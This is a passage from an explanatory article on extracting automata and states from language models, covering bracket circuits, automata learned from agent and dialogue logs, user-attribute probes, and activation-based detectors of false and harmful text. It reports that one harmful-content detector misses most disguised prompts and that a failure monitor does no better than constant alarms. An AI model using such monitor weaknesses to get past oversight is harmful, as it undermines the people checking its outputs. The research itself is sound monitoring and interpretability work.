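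One of their 20 test tasks asks whether a Python list should end with one closing square bracket or two. To find the circuit, they first used an algorithm that removes as many components as possible while keeping the model good at the task. It replaces each removed component with its average activation. They then simplified the result by hand. The final circuit has seven nodes and four connections, and works in three steps:

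1. The token for an opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 averages the detector over the whole context. This average serves as the nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. If it is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets.

Suppose the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of ten tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. A nested list of ten tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so it closes two. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05, and the model closes only one. Stray opening brackets raise the average. If two unmatched opening brackets come before a flat list and the whole context is 15 tokens long, the average is 3/15 = 0.2, and the model closes two.

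Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from the circuit and then observed them in the full model. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice, and it closed long nested lists only once. The failure on long lists also occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so it was not a side effect of the sparse weights.

The averaging head attends almost equally to every token, so an observer would have learned nothing about brackets from its attention pattern. Gao and colleagues understood the head by tracing what it averages and which later head uses the result.

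The simple diagram is incomplete. Gao and colleagues adjusted the strength of two activations to make up for components they considered redundant, and omitted 59 channels and neurons from the description. They say they are "reasonably confident" of the mechanism on this task, but note that replacing components with their averages is a weaker test than the strictest ones available. Training a sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of the same ability, which rules out sparse versions of the largest language models for now.

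### Correct components outweighed by faulty ones

Larger pretrained models close brackets with less tidy machinery. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a Python print statement and left it unfinished, as in `print(str(str(454`. The model had to complete it with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All seven models were at least 99% accurate when they had to close one or two, but most of them failed at greater depth:

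| Model | Three to close | Four to close |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues then examined what each attention head and MLP neuron adds directly to the scores of the four possible answers. They counted a component as accurate at a given depth if it ranked the right answer highest at least 70% of the time. Most of the components that met this threshold did so at only one depth. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were accurate at one depth, six at two, and one at all four. That head was right almost every time, while the complete model averaged 96%.

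Many components raise the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. When four parentheses are needed, one CodeLlama neuron promotes the tokens for both four and three. The model's answer depends on the sum of all these contributions, and Rai and colleagues argue that mistakes happen when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

To test this, the researchers multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting just five heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%. With the same heads boosted at every depth, accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed nearly perfect, so the boost did not simply push the model towards longer answers. The only case that did not reach about 100% was GPT-2 Small with four parentheses to close.

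They also looked for circuits with activation patching and boosted the heads that had the largest effects. This worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters, but not in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten reliable heads gave about 100% accuracy when four brackets had to be closed. Adding five heads that patching had picked out at earlier token positions reduced it to 4%, so boosting a component that matters for an answer does not always improve the answer. In Pythia-6.9b, two separate sets of four heads were each enough for nearly perfect accuracy, so such a model may not have a single circuit to find.

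The prompts at each depth differ only in a three-digit number, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that this artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. A head that counts how often `str` appears might also score 100% without matching any parentheses. The paper's evidence that correct answers are present in the model but overridden is strong for this template and less certain for ordinary code.

### Which mistakes would each method have revealed?

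An extracted automaton would have shown GPT-2 XL's errors almost at once, since three opening parentheses are enough to trigger them, but it would not have shown that parts of the model favour the right answer. For the sparse model, L* would have found the failure on long lists only if the test strings were long enough. L* would also have missed the stray bracket in the comment unless the alphabet included the symbols needed to write a comment.

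Gao and colleagues' circuit did better on these two failures because it pointed to inputs that nobody had thought to test. However, they traced it on a choice between one and two closing brackets of a single type, so it doesn't show how the model would handle `[()`. A last-opener model gets that input wrong, and an extractor with both bracket types in its alphabet could find the error. Rai and colleagues started from errors they already knew about and looked for the cause.

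A probe could easily have given a false impression of GPT-2 XL. One of the model's heads usually favours the right answer when there are one, two or three parentheses to close, so a probe on that head's output would probably succeed at depth three, where the model itself is always wrong. In the sparse model, the result would depend on the probe's training data. A simple probe trained on short lists might get long ones wrong just as the model does. A more flexible probe trained on lists of many lengths could learn to correct for length, which would hide the model's fault.

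Extraction can also hide a model's faults. Zhang, Wei and Sun extracted an automaton from a small transformer trained on one bracket type nested up to four deep. They report that the automaton is completely correct, although the transformer classified only 95.6% of strings correctly and agreed with the automaton on 95.4%. The automaton therefore describes the language the transformer was meant to learn and leaves out nearly all of the transformer's mistakes.

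As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a bracket automaton extracted from a large pretrained language model. The closest evidence comes from tests of behaviour. For example, *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) prompts frontier models to keep a stack of 30 bracket types, up to five deep, and to write the closing bracket for the top of the stack after every symbol. The full automaton for this task has about 25 million live states. Because the prompt includes the algorithm, success would show that the model can follow it, not that it tracks brackets this way when it writes code.

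The seven-state language would need far fewer queries, at 83 membership queries plus the test strings. Its alphabet is difficult to choose, however, because the tokenizers of all seven models in Rai and colleagues' study have single tokens for two, three and four closing parentheses. The researchers found that a model that starts with the token for two when four are needed can hardly ever finish correctly. A guide that allowed only single brackets would therefore have the same drawback as the single-digit guide for GPT-2.

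## What do automata learned from dialogues and agent runs describe?

A bracket experiment on a pretrained model needs an artificially small alphabet, but the kinds of action an agent takes already form one. An agent is a language model that runs inside a harness (the prompts, tools and control code that let it act). A coding agent may use hundreds of different commands, but most of them search for something, edit a file or run a program. If each kind of action gets its own symbol, the log of a run becomes a string over a small alphabet. Transcripts of customer-service conversations can be converted to strings in the same way.

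Researchers have learned automata from thousands of such logs without querying the agent. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) calls this passive learning. Active learning, which includes L*, queries the system and may require many interactions. With an agent, each interaction could be a complete run with real tools. Passive learning avoids these runs, but when it is unclear whether two states differ, it can't try another continuation to find out.

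The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Map each message or tool call to a symbol.
2. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a recorded run.
3. Merge states according to some rule.

The tree accepts only the recorded runs and their beginnings. Merging its states produces an automaton that also accepts runs outside the log, and the merging rule determines which ones.

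### What the recordings leave open

Recorded runs are positive examples, meaning they show what the agent did but not which behaviors were impossible for it. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone are not, in general, enough to identify the automaton that produced them, even with an unlimited supply.

Suppose an agent searches and edits in a cycle before it submits its work, and the log contains runs with one, two and three cycles. The agent may be limited to three cycles, or it may be able to do any number. No learning algorithm can eventually reach the right answer both for every possible limit and for the unlimited case. If an algorithm always takes the longest run so far as the limit, it will never conclude that the agent can do any number of cycles, because each longer run only raises the limit. If it switches to "any number" at some point, it will be wrong about an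 agent whose limit is the longest run seen so far, and further runs will never correct it, because everything that agent does is compatible with "any number".

One negative example, such as a run of four cycles known to be impossible, would rule out "any number" of cycles. L* gets such examples from its membership queries. A passive learner has to rely on an assumption instead, here the merging rule.

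### Merging by the last action

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a very simple rule. They merge two states whenever the same action leads into both. Take the run

user → search → edit → search → execute

The prefix tree for this run is a chain of six states, the start and one after each action. A search leads into two of them, so they become one. That leaves five states (start, user, search, edit and execute) and the transitions start → user, user → search, search → edit, edit → search and search → execute. The merged machine has a loop between search and edit. It accepts a run that goes round the loop ten times and one that skips editing, although neither is in the log.

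The machine always has one more state than there are different actions, so an agent that picked its tools at random would give a machine of the same size. Finally, Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

They applied the method to twelve public datasets. The datasets had 184 to 8,337 runs each and covered tasks such as coding, web browsing, computer and phone use, and customer service. The alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols, so the machines had 7 to 43 states. Each machine took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

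The main measure of fidelity is replay fitness, the share of a run that the machine can follow before it meets a missing transition. In the example, the run user → search → execute → edit has a fitness of 3/4, because nothing leads out of execute. On runs held back from learning, average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. The results for SWE-agent, a coding agent with 2,000 recorded runs, show how little this number means by itself:

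| Method | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by last action | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| RPNI, stopped after 120 seconds | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

EDSM has the best score because its single state accepts everything. RPNI is a classic algorithm for learning a DFA from labelled examples, and here it had no negative ones. The textbook version merges two states unless the merge would make the machine accept a negative example, so it should have ended up with one state, as EDSM did. Instead it produced 59,510 states. Cho and colleagues present this as a sign of how compact their own machine is, but it probably has more to do with the implementation and the time limit than with the agent. Alergia is the fairer comparison because it is designed for positive examples, and there the difference is 25 states against 35.

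A useful machine also has to reject some sequences. On the datasets tested, the last-action machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs whose actions had been shuffled. But shuffling is a fairly crude test because it breaks the turn-taking between the agent, its tools and the user. Deleting one message is a subtler change, and 39% of the telecom customer-service runs altered this way still replayed without an error.

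### Memory beyond the last action

Suppose a service agent gives refunds only to customers whose identity it has checked. One run goes check → message → refund. In another, the agent skips the check and receives a message. By the Myhill–Nerode definition, the two runs are in different states after the message, because a refund can follow only in the first. The last-action machine puts both in the state "message", so it allows refunds without a check even if the agent always follows the rule.

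Machines of this kind are n-gram models with n = 2. Cho and colleagues confirm that the machines' next-step predictions are almost identical to those of a table of adjacent pairs. They also measured the average uncertainty about the next action on SWE-agent, which is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. The last action therefore removes about half of the uncertainty, but the one before it removes another quarter of a bit.

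The log format may be part of the reason. Nearly half of visits on SWE-agent are to the state for a plain user message, and command results apparently reach the agent as user messages. After each result, the machine no longer records whether the agent had just searched or edited. A predictor that used the last seven symbols needed 0.69 bits per step, compared with 1.07 for the last-action machine.

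### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues also used the machines to predict failure. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Replay fitness scored about 0.5, because the machines accept failed runs as readily as successful ones. A classifier that used statistics for each state scored much better, from 0.77 to 0.94 on the eight datasets of real runs, with the highest score on telecom customer service.

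It is less clear how much the automaton contributes to this. The statistics include message lengths and error rates, which are not part of the automaton. Because a state is just the last action, the error rate in the edit state is the same as the error rate of edits. On the telecom data, a small neural network scored 0.962 in cross-validation with only the action counts, length and variety of each run, and 0.969 with the statistics for each state.

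A monitor that stops runs early has a similar problem. On SWE-agent, it flagged 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs fail, so raising an alarm on every run would have been correct almost as often. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, slightly lower than the 0.914 for constant alarms.

### Letting a language model choose the symbols

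Cho and colleagues map messages to symbols with fixed rules for each dataset. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step. The model reads the recorded runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results, including how useful each result was. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels every step of every run with a pair of categories.

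Alergia learns the automaton from these labels. It also starts from a prefix tree, but it merges two states only if the actions that follow them have similar frequencies, at the next step and every later one. In the refund example, suppose refunds follow 40 of 100 messages sent after an identity check and none of 100 messages sent without one. The difference is too large to be chance, so Alergia keeps two separate "message" states. Unlike last-action states, its states can therefore carry information from earlier in the run.

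The number of states then depends on the amount of data, since small differences only become significant in a large log. Cho and colleagues found that Alergia gave about as many states as their own rule on datasets of up to 500 runs. On 7,735 phone-use runs, Alergia gave 24 states and their rule gave 7.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested their method on a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security weaknesses in computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines, with at most 20 turns per run. The learned automata show which kinds of discovery usually come before success and where the agent loops without making progress. In one scenario, the agent used a decisive discovery immediately in only 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that the reason for this can't be read from the automaton.

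Two of the automata had 57 and 41 states, and the researchers cut each to seven for display. For one, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the other, they removed unlikely transitions and collapsed loops into single states, one of which hid an important step. The smaller diagrams are readable, but they show the route to success rather than the agent's whole behaviour.

The automata also helped guide weaker models. With step-by-step hints, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 without them. This suggests that the states capture something relevant to the task, though the hints also drew on stored actions from the original runs.

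The automata need more testing as descriptions of the agent. Twenty runs of 20 turns give at most 400 steps, an average of about seven per state for the 57-state machine, so many of its probabilities must be rough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how well the automata predict new runs. The labels may also introduce error, because the language model sees a complete run when it labels the steps. It could call an early result useful because the run later succeeded, and the link between "useful result" and success would then come partly from the labelling.

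### Testing whether the current state is enough

An automaton with probabilities makes the same assumption as a Markov chain, and researchers can test that assumption on recorded runs. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit a Markov chain to agent runs to estimate their reliability and accept the chain only if it passes two checks.

One check compares how long successful runs take in the data with how long the chain predicts they will take. The other fits a second model, in which the next state depends on the last two states, and compares it with the chain using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A model's AIC improves with its fit to the data and worsens with each extra parameter. If the second model has the better AIC despite its many extra parameters, the current state alone is not enough to predict the next one.

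Tran-Truong and Le tried the checks on synthetic runs for which they knew how many earlier steps affected the next one. Both checks accepted a one-step chain for all 30 sets of runs generated by one. In another 15 sets, the next step depended on the previous step as well as the current one. The comparison of running times still accepted a one-step chain for all 15, while AIC rejected it every time. An automaton can therefore predict very well when runs will finish even though its states are wrong.

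All of these tests used synthetic runs. The paper also reports good results for seven well-known agent frameworks, but the researchers generated those runs from Markov chains and say this does not prove that real agent runs are Markov. The entropies from SWE-agent suggest that real runs would often fail the test when the state is the last action, because a quarter of a bit per step adds up to far more than the penalty over tens of thousands of steps. Even passing would not rule out longer memory. In the refund example, the identity check might come ten messages before the refund, and a comparison between one and two steps of memory could easily miss that dependence.

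### Slots, goals and dialogue flows

Designers of dialogue systems have long defined state as the user's goal and a set of slots. A slot is a named piece of information the system needs for the goal. If a user writes "I need to get to Oslo on Friday", the goal is to book a flight, the destination slot contains Oslo, the date slot contains Friday, and the origin slot is empty. The system should next ask where the user is travelling from.

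This is a factored description, like the list of people and rooms in the house example. With 50 cities, 30 dates and slots that can be empty, a flat automaton for the three slots would need 51 × 51 × 31 = 80,631 states. It would need eight if it only recorded which slots are filled.

Dialogue structure induction tries to recover such states, or at least the order of the steps, from transcripts. *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations* (2024) describes a typical pipeline, which assigns each turn an intent, such as "asks for a refund", and sometimes slots. It then connects the intents in a graph and searches the graph for common paths.

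Most of the difficulty is deciding which turns count as the same. "What day would you like to fly?" and "When should I book the table for?" both ask for a date, though the topics differ. In *Dialog2Flow*, Burdisso, Madikeri and Motlicek (2024) trained a model on twenty annotated datasets to place sentences close together when they perform the same action. They report that this groups sentences better than other representations do. Merging turns too freely has the same effect here as with agents. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Task-Oriented Dialogue Flows* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm whose graphs had so many unwanted paths and loops that a dialogue system could not use them.

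More recent methods have a language model write the flow. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) has the model play one role that asks questions about past conversations, such as what happens next if there is a system error, and another that answers them. This is meant to avoid a flow that asks for the customer's membership level even after an error has made that pointless. *WISE-Flow* (2026) has a language model draft action blocks with prerequisites and possible next steps. A prerequisite such as "identity checked" would supply what the last-action machine lacks in the refund example. But the model could also add a prerequisite that sounds sensible without support from the transcripts, so someone has to check the draft against them.

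A flow learned from conversations with human staff describes how a company handles its customers, and a language model need not be involved. If the company then gives the flow to an agent as instructions, the flow becomes part of the harness, and we expect to find it again in the agent's logs.

Learning the automaton by querying the chatbot would give more direct evidence about it. Such work seems rare as of October 2026. The closest example is *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns workflow graphs for testing agents whose internals the tester cannot see. A full extraction with L* would need a fixed set of user messages, a fresh conversation for every query, and a way to handle different answers to the same message.

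### What probes find about the user

Transcripts can't show what a model represents internally about a conversation, so some researchers have used probes. They have mostly probed for information about who the user is rather than for slots and goals.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. The probes predicted a simulated user's assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the model's activations after synthetic conversations. Their accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents these attributes of its user.

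*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of this accuracy the wording alone could explain. It trained simple classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without any pretrained model:

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

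The user's messages alone were enough to produce this result. A simulated child writes like a child, and a probe can detect that from any activations that preserve the words. The model may still represent its user, but these accuracies can't establish that it does. Establishing it would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

A model may not use information about the user even when a probe can decode it from the activations. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name at the end of a message and a gender-associated feature of writing style. Probes classified the name as male or female with an accuracy of up to 0.717, where chance is 0.5, and classified the style with an accuracy above 0.975. The style affected the model's outputs, but the name did not. An automaton extracted from those outputs would therefore put two messages that differ only in the name into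 the same state, although a probe can partly separate them.

Conversations also change over time, which makes probing harder. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trains probes on users' introductions and applies them again after one, three and six more rounds. This procedure assumes that the model represents the attribute in the same way throughout. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption, because it finds that the directions in the activations that separate factual from non-factual answers can shift a great deal as a conversation goes on. When a probe's reading changes mid-conversation, the model may have changed its estimate of the user, or the probe may have stopped working.

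### Model, harness or choice of symbols?

Cho and colleagues took their customer-service data from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did the same tasks. A single machine built from the runs of all four replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes an agent's structure more than the language model does.

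The perfect score is weak evidence that the four models make the same transitions, because merging never removes a transition. The combined machine contains everything that any of the models did more than once. Runs from four models that behaved completely differently would also replay perfectly, as long as each model was consistent. A harder test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. In that test, average fitness was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models make largely the same transitions.

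Some of those transitions are the same for any model because the harness determines them. In the retail data, for example, the tool's reply always follows a request for order details. For the rest, the comparison can't separate the model's influence from the harness's, because the models changed while the tools, tasks and prompts stayed the same. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment that would support it is still missing. One would also have to run the same model in different harnesses and see whether changing the model or the harness alters the automaton more.

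The differences between the four models are easier to interpret because all four had the same harness. Cho and colleagues find that the models differ in how often they take each transition, which replay fitness ignores. Failure predictors had an average AUROC of 0.877 on the model whose runs they were trained on and 0.786 on the others, which suggests that ways of failing are partly specific to each model. This finding is about the models, but it comes almost entirely from the statistics attached to the automaton rather than from its states.

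The number of states, however, is mostly the analyst's choice. On SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues also tried an alphabet with only two symbols, one for each role in the conversation. By their rule, that gives three states instead of 25, and replay fitness was 1.000. Some apparent findings about behaviour also result from the analyst's choices. The machine built from failed runs had 16 states that the machine built from successful runs lacked, but all 16 came from rare variants in how the extraction rules parsed tool output, so they are not evidence that failing agents reach situations that successful agents do not.

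## Can the states be read from the model's activations?

The log of an agent's run mixes the language model's behaviour with that of its harness. Activations come only from the model, so some researchers look for states there. The earliest extraction methods for recurrent networks also used activations, dividing the hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as a state. A large language model has far bigger vectors, and the experimenter still has to choose the boundaries between regions.

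### From vectors to a Markov chain

Most versions of the method have four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its activations at every token. Llama-7b has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which makes 131,072 numbers per token.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most. Each vector becomes a short list of coordinates, one for each direction kept.
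3. Divide the shortened vectors into regions, either with a regular grid or with an algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters. Each region counts as a state.
4. Follow each text from token to token and count the moves between regions. If 30 of the 120 moves out of region 5 lead to region 9, that transition gets a probability of 0.25.

The result is a Markov chain. Its transitions, unlike a DFA's, carry no symbols, so the chain records how often region 9 follows region 5 but not which tokens lead there. Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, consider separate transitions for each token infeasible because a language model's vocabulary is too large. Wei and Sun had met this problem in their earlier work on recurrent networks, where most words were too rare for their transitions to be estimated well.

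A grid that divides each of K components into M intervals has M^K cells, so its size grows quickly. Three components with five intervals each give 125 cells, ten with five give 9,765,625, and ten with fifteen give about 577 billion. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tried all three sizes, and its best result on one task came from a grid with more than 100 billion cells. The 11,484 texts in the dataset could visit at most about 1.1 million cells even if each were 100 tokens long, so nearly all the "states" in such a machine are empty. Clustering avoids this because it puts regions only where there are vectors.

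### Detecting false and harmful text

Researchers have mostly used these chains as detectors. LUNA gives each region a score based on the texts that pass through it. To detect hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), it uses the average truthfulness of the training answers that visit the region. A new answer gets the average score of the regions it visits. In one example, a model's answer includes the false statement that water vapour is denser than air, and the chain enters a low-scoring region at the word "denser".

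Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trying to detect hallucinations, wrong code, adversarial inputs and text in an unusual style. Among the combinations that separated normal from abnormal cases at all, the average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the task and model. The best combination for each task scored between 0.65 and 0.90. The 0.90 was for detecting wrong code on a benchmark of only 164 problems, so choosing the best of 180 combinations probably makes the method look better than it is.

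A year later, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, reported higher scores with a method called PoLLMgraph. They kept 1,024 components, formed 250 regions and trained a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states on the sequences of regions. On four 13-billion-parameter models, PoLLMgraph detected false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. The best of five existing detectors reached 0.67, and a plain Markov chain on the same kind of regions scored 0.64 to 0.73.

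Zhu and colleagues attribute their success to the model's transitions between states. Their formula for scoring an answer, however, leaves the transitions out. Write s_t for the hidden state at token t and y for whether the answer is false. To make the calculation easier, they assume

Pr(s_t | s_{t−1}, y) = Pr(s_t | y)

so the probability of a hidden state no longer depends on the one before it. Each token then contributes to the score separately, and an answer that visited the same regions in reverse order would get the same score. Transitions still matter when the hidden Markov model is being trained, but the final prediction depends only on which regions an answer visits and how often.

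The errors also raise doubts about what the regions represent. The detector accepted the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and rejected true answers about Napoleon's height and about eating watermelon seeds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that unusual combinations of words trigger false alarms.

ReGA detects only harmful content. It takes eight components from the model's middle layer, chosen using a set of safe and harmful texts, and forms 32 clusters. A cluster's safety score is the share of its training texts that are safe. To judge a new text, ReGA adds the scores of its last three clusters to the probabilities of the two transitions between them, which it estimates from safe texts only. On six models with about 7 billion parameters each, its average AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations.

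Wei and colleagues also compared ReGA with other detectors on two datasets they had not used to build it. At one fixed threshold per detector, the average results were:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Ordinary prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGA | 81% | 97% |
| Neural network trained on the same activations | 56% | 99% |
| Markov chain built as in LUNA | 21% | 87% |
| The language model itself, asked to judge | 50% | 64% |
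| Filter for improbable text | 4% | 89% |

In the table, ReGA best balances catching harmful prompts with allowing ordinary ones. But the neural network allowed slightly more of the ordinary prompts, and it would have caught more of the harmful ones with a different threshold, so the gap between the two methods in the table is too large by an unknown amount. ReGA also caught only 35% of harmful prompts that attackers had disguised, and only 14% of those from the hardest collection. Its clusters may respond partly to how harmful requests usually look.

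Transitions do contribute in ReGA. For prompts, the cluster scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.920, the transitions alone 0.865, and both together 0.975. In one example, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities starts in a cluster with a safety score of 0.92 and moves to one with a score of 0.12, a transition that almost never occurs in safe texts.

However, the number of clusters isn't evidence of how many safety states the model has, because eight clusters work about as well as 64. Wei and colleagues tried 16 combinations of 8 to 64 clusters and 2 to 16 components on one model, Vicuna, and the AUROC for prompts was above 0.98 in 13 of them. Eight clusters with two components scored 0.988, and 64 clusters with 16 components scored 0.987.

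Some newer detectors don't use states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer, applies PCA and trains a linear classifier on the result. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, and the detector reduces to one weighted sum of activations. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) keeps the order but analyses the continuous path of the hidden vectors relative to a few reference points. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) did cluster activations, after reducing them to 100 components. It found no obvious pattern, although two clusters had a slightly higher rate of hallucination.

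In LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA, a region's meaning is little more than the average label of the texts whose activations fall in it. A safety score of 0.12 means that 88% of the training texts in a cluster were harmful, but it doesn't show what the model has retained about them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to read the meaning of ReGA's clusters directly.

### Does the same token lead to the same cluster?

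A cluster can predict a label well without being an automaton state. Suppose a detector puts "How do I kill a" and "How do I thank a" in the same cluster, because both are harmless so far (the first could continue with "process"). If we add "neighbour" to each, the first text becomes harmful and the second does not. The word is a distinguishing continuation, so the two prefixes belong in different states.

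In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. To test whether clusters of activations have this property, we can take many texts that end in one cluster, add the same token to each, run the model again and check whether they all end in the same next cluster. If 190 out of 200 do, the cluster is 95% consistent for that token. If 110 go to one cluster and 90 to another, the original cluster combines two states and should be split. Texts in the same cluster should also produce the same output, or at least similar next-token probabilities.

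Clusters can get a high score just by grouping similar tokens, because the activations at a token depend heavily on the token itself. Every text ending in "neighbour" might then land in the same cluster, whatever came before. The clusters would be perfectly consistent, but the machine's states would record only the last token, like the agent machines whose states record only the last action. The experimenter therefore also has to check whether the old cluster and the new token together predict the new cluster better than the new token does alone.

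A low score can also be misleading. A transformer can use information stored at earlier positions, which the experimenter may not have recorded. Two texts may therefore have nearly identical activations at the current token even though the model treats them differently later.

LUNA's twelve quality measures include how well the chain fits its training texts and how often new texts reach unseen regions, but none checks whether the same token leads to the same region. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* can also form its states by clustering vectors that encode an agent's steps, and its comparison between one and two steps of memory would be just as easy to run on clusters of activations. This comparison is a weaker test than adding tokens because it ignores which token caused each move, but it could show that the current cluster leaves out something important.

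### Models that have to use discrete codes

If activations don't fall into clear groups, an experimenter can change the model so that they do. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a codebook, a fixed list of vectors called codes, at several points in every layer. At each point, the model compares its activation with all the codes and passes on only the sum of the k most similar. With k = 1, a single code replaces the whole activation. The model needs more training to work with the codebooks.

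Tamkin and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely. A four-layer transformer learned to continue sequences such as 18, 00, 39, reading one digit at a time. Many codes each came to stand for a single state. When one of these codes was active, the sequence was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. They then replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the model's MLP layers, and its predictions shifted almost entirely to the successors of the new state.

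The restriction made the model worse at its task. The original transformer produced valid transitions 96.77% of the time, while the analysed version, with k = 1 throughout, did so 63.65% of the time. Setting k to 128 raised this to 95.82%, but up to 128 codes are then active at each point, and a reader has to interpret them in combination.

The task is also easier than it looks, because the two most recent digits identify the current state and a code only has to record them. The experiment therefore shows that codes can represent states and that the model uses them, but it doesn't show that codes would capture a state that depends on much earlier text.

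On ordinary text, the codes look less like states. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a 410-million-parameter language model, with eight codes active for each head. Next-token accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as that of a 160-million-parameter model without codebooks. Some codes stood for topics such as dragons, and activating one made the model write about its topic. Because many codes are active at once, each is closer to a variable in a factored description than to a state in a flat automaton.

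Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes something closer to an automaton in a one-layer transformer. The paper divides the model's activations into features, which are directions that tend to have one recognisable meaning. One feature is active on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely to come next. Another is active on underscores in all-capitals names and makes more capitals likely. Together, they can produce variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

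The researchers compare such chains to finite-state automata, but each link passes through a token that the model writes. If the underscore feature is active after every underscore in a name, the chain may carry information about only the last token or two. We could test this by adding an underscore to the end of texts that differ only in their earlier tokens and checking whether the same features become active. Other features are active at the same time, so a single feature is at most part of a state.

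### Beliefs about a hidden state

Sometimes a reader can't know the current state and can only assign a probability to each possible one. For example, a process might repeat three steps, writing 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it is either the fixed 1 or the random digit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next digit is therefore random with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second digit is also 1, it must be the random digit, so 0 comes next.

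If the second digit is 0 instead, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was before the reader had seen any digits. But the two situations differ in what the reader can predict after seeing another 0. After 10, a 0 means the next digit must be 1, whereas at the start, a 0 means the next digit has only a 2/3 chance of being 1.

The probabilities that the reader gives to the hidden states form a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it:

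η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief and η′ is the new one. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and producing the token x. Dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The old belief and the next token determine the new belief, as in a deterministic automaton. If there are finitely many beliefs, they are the states of a PDFA. The process above has seven beliefs, but many simple processes have infinitely many.

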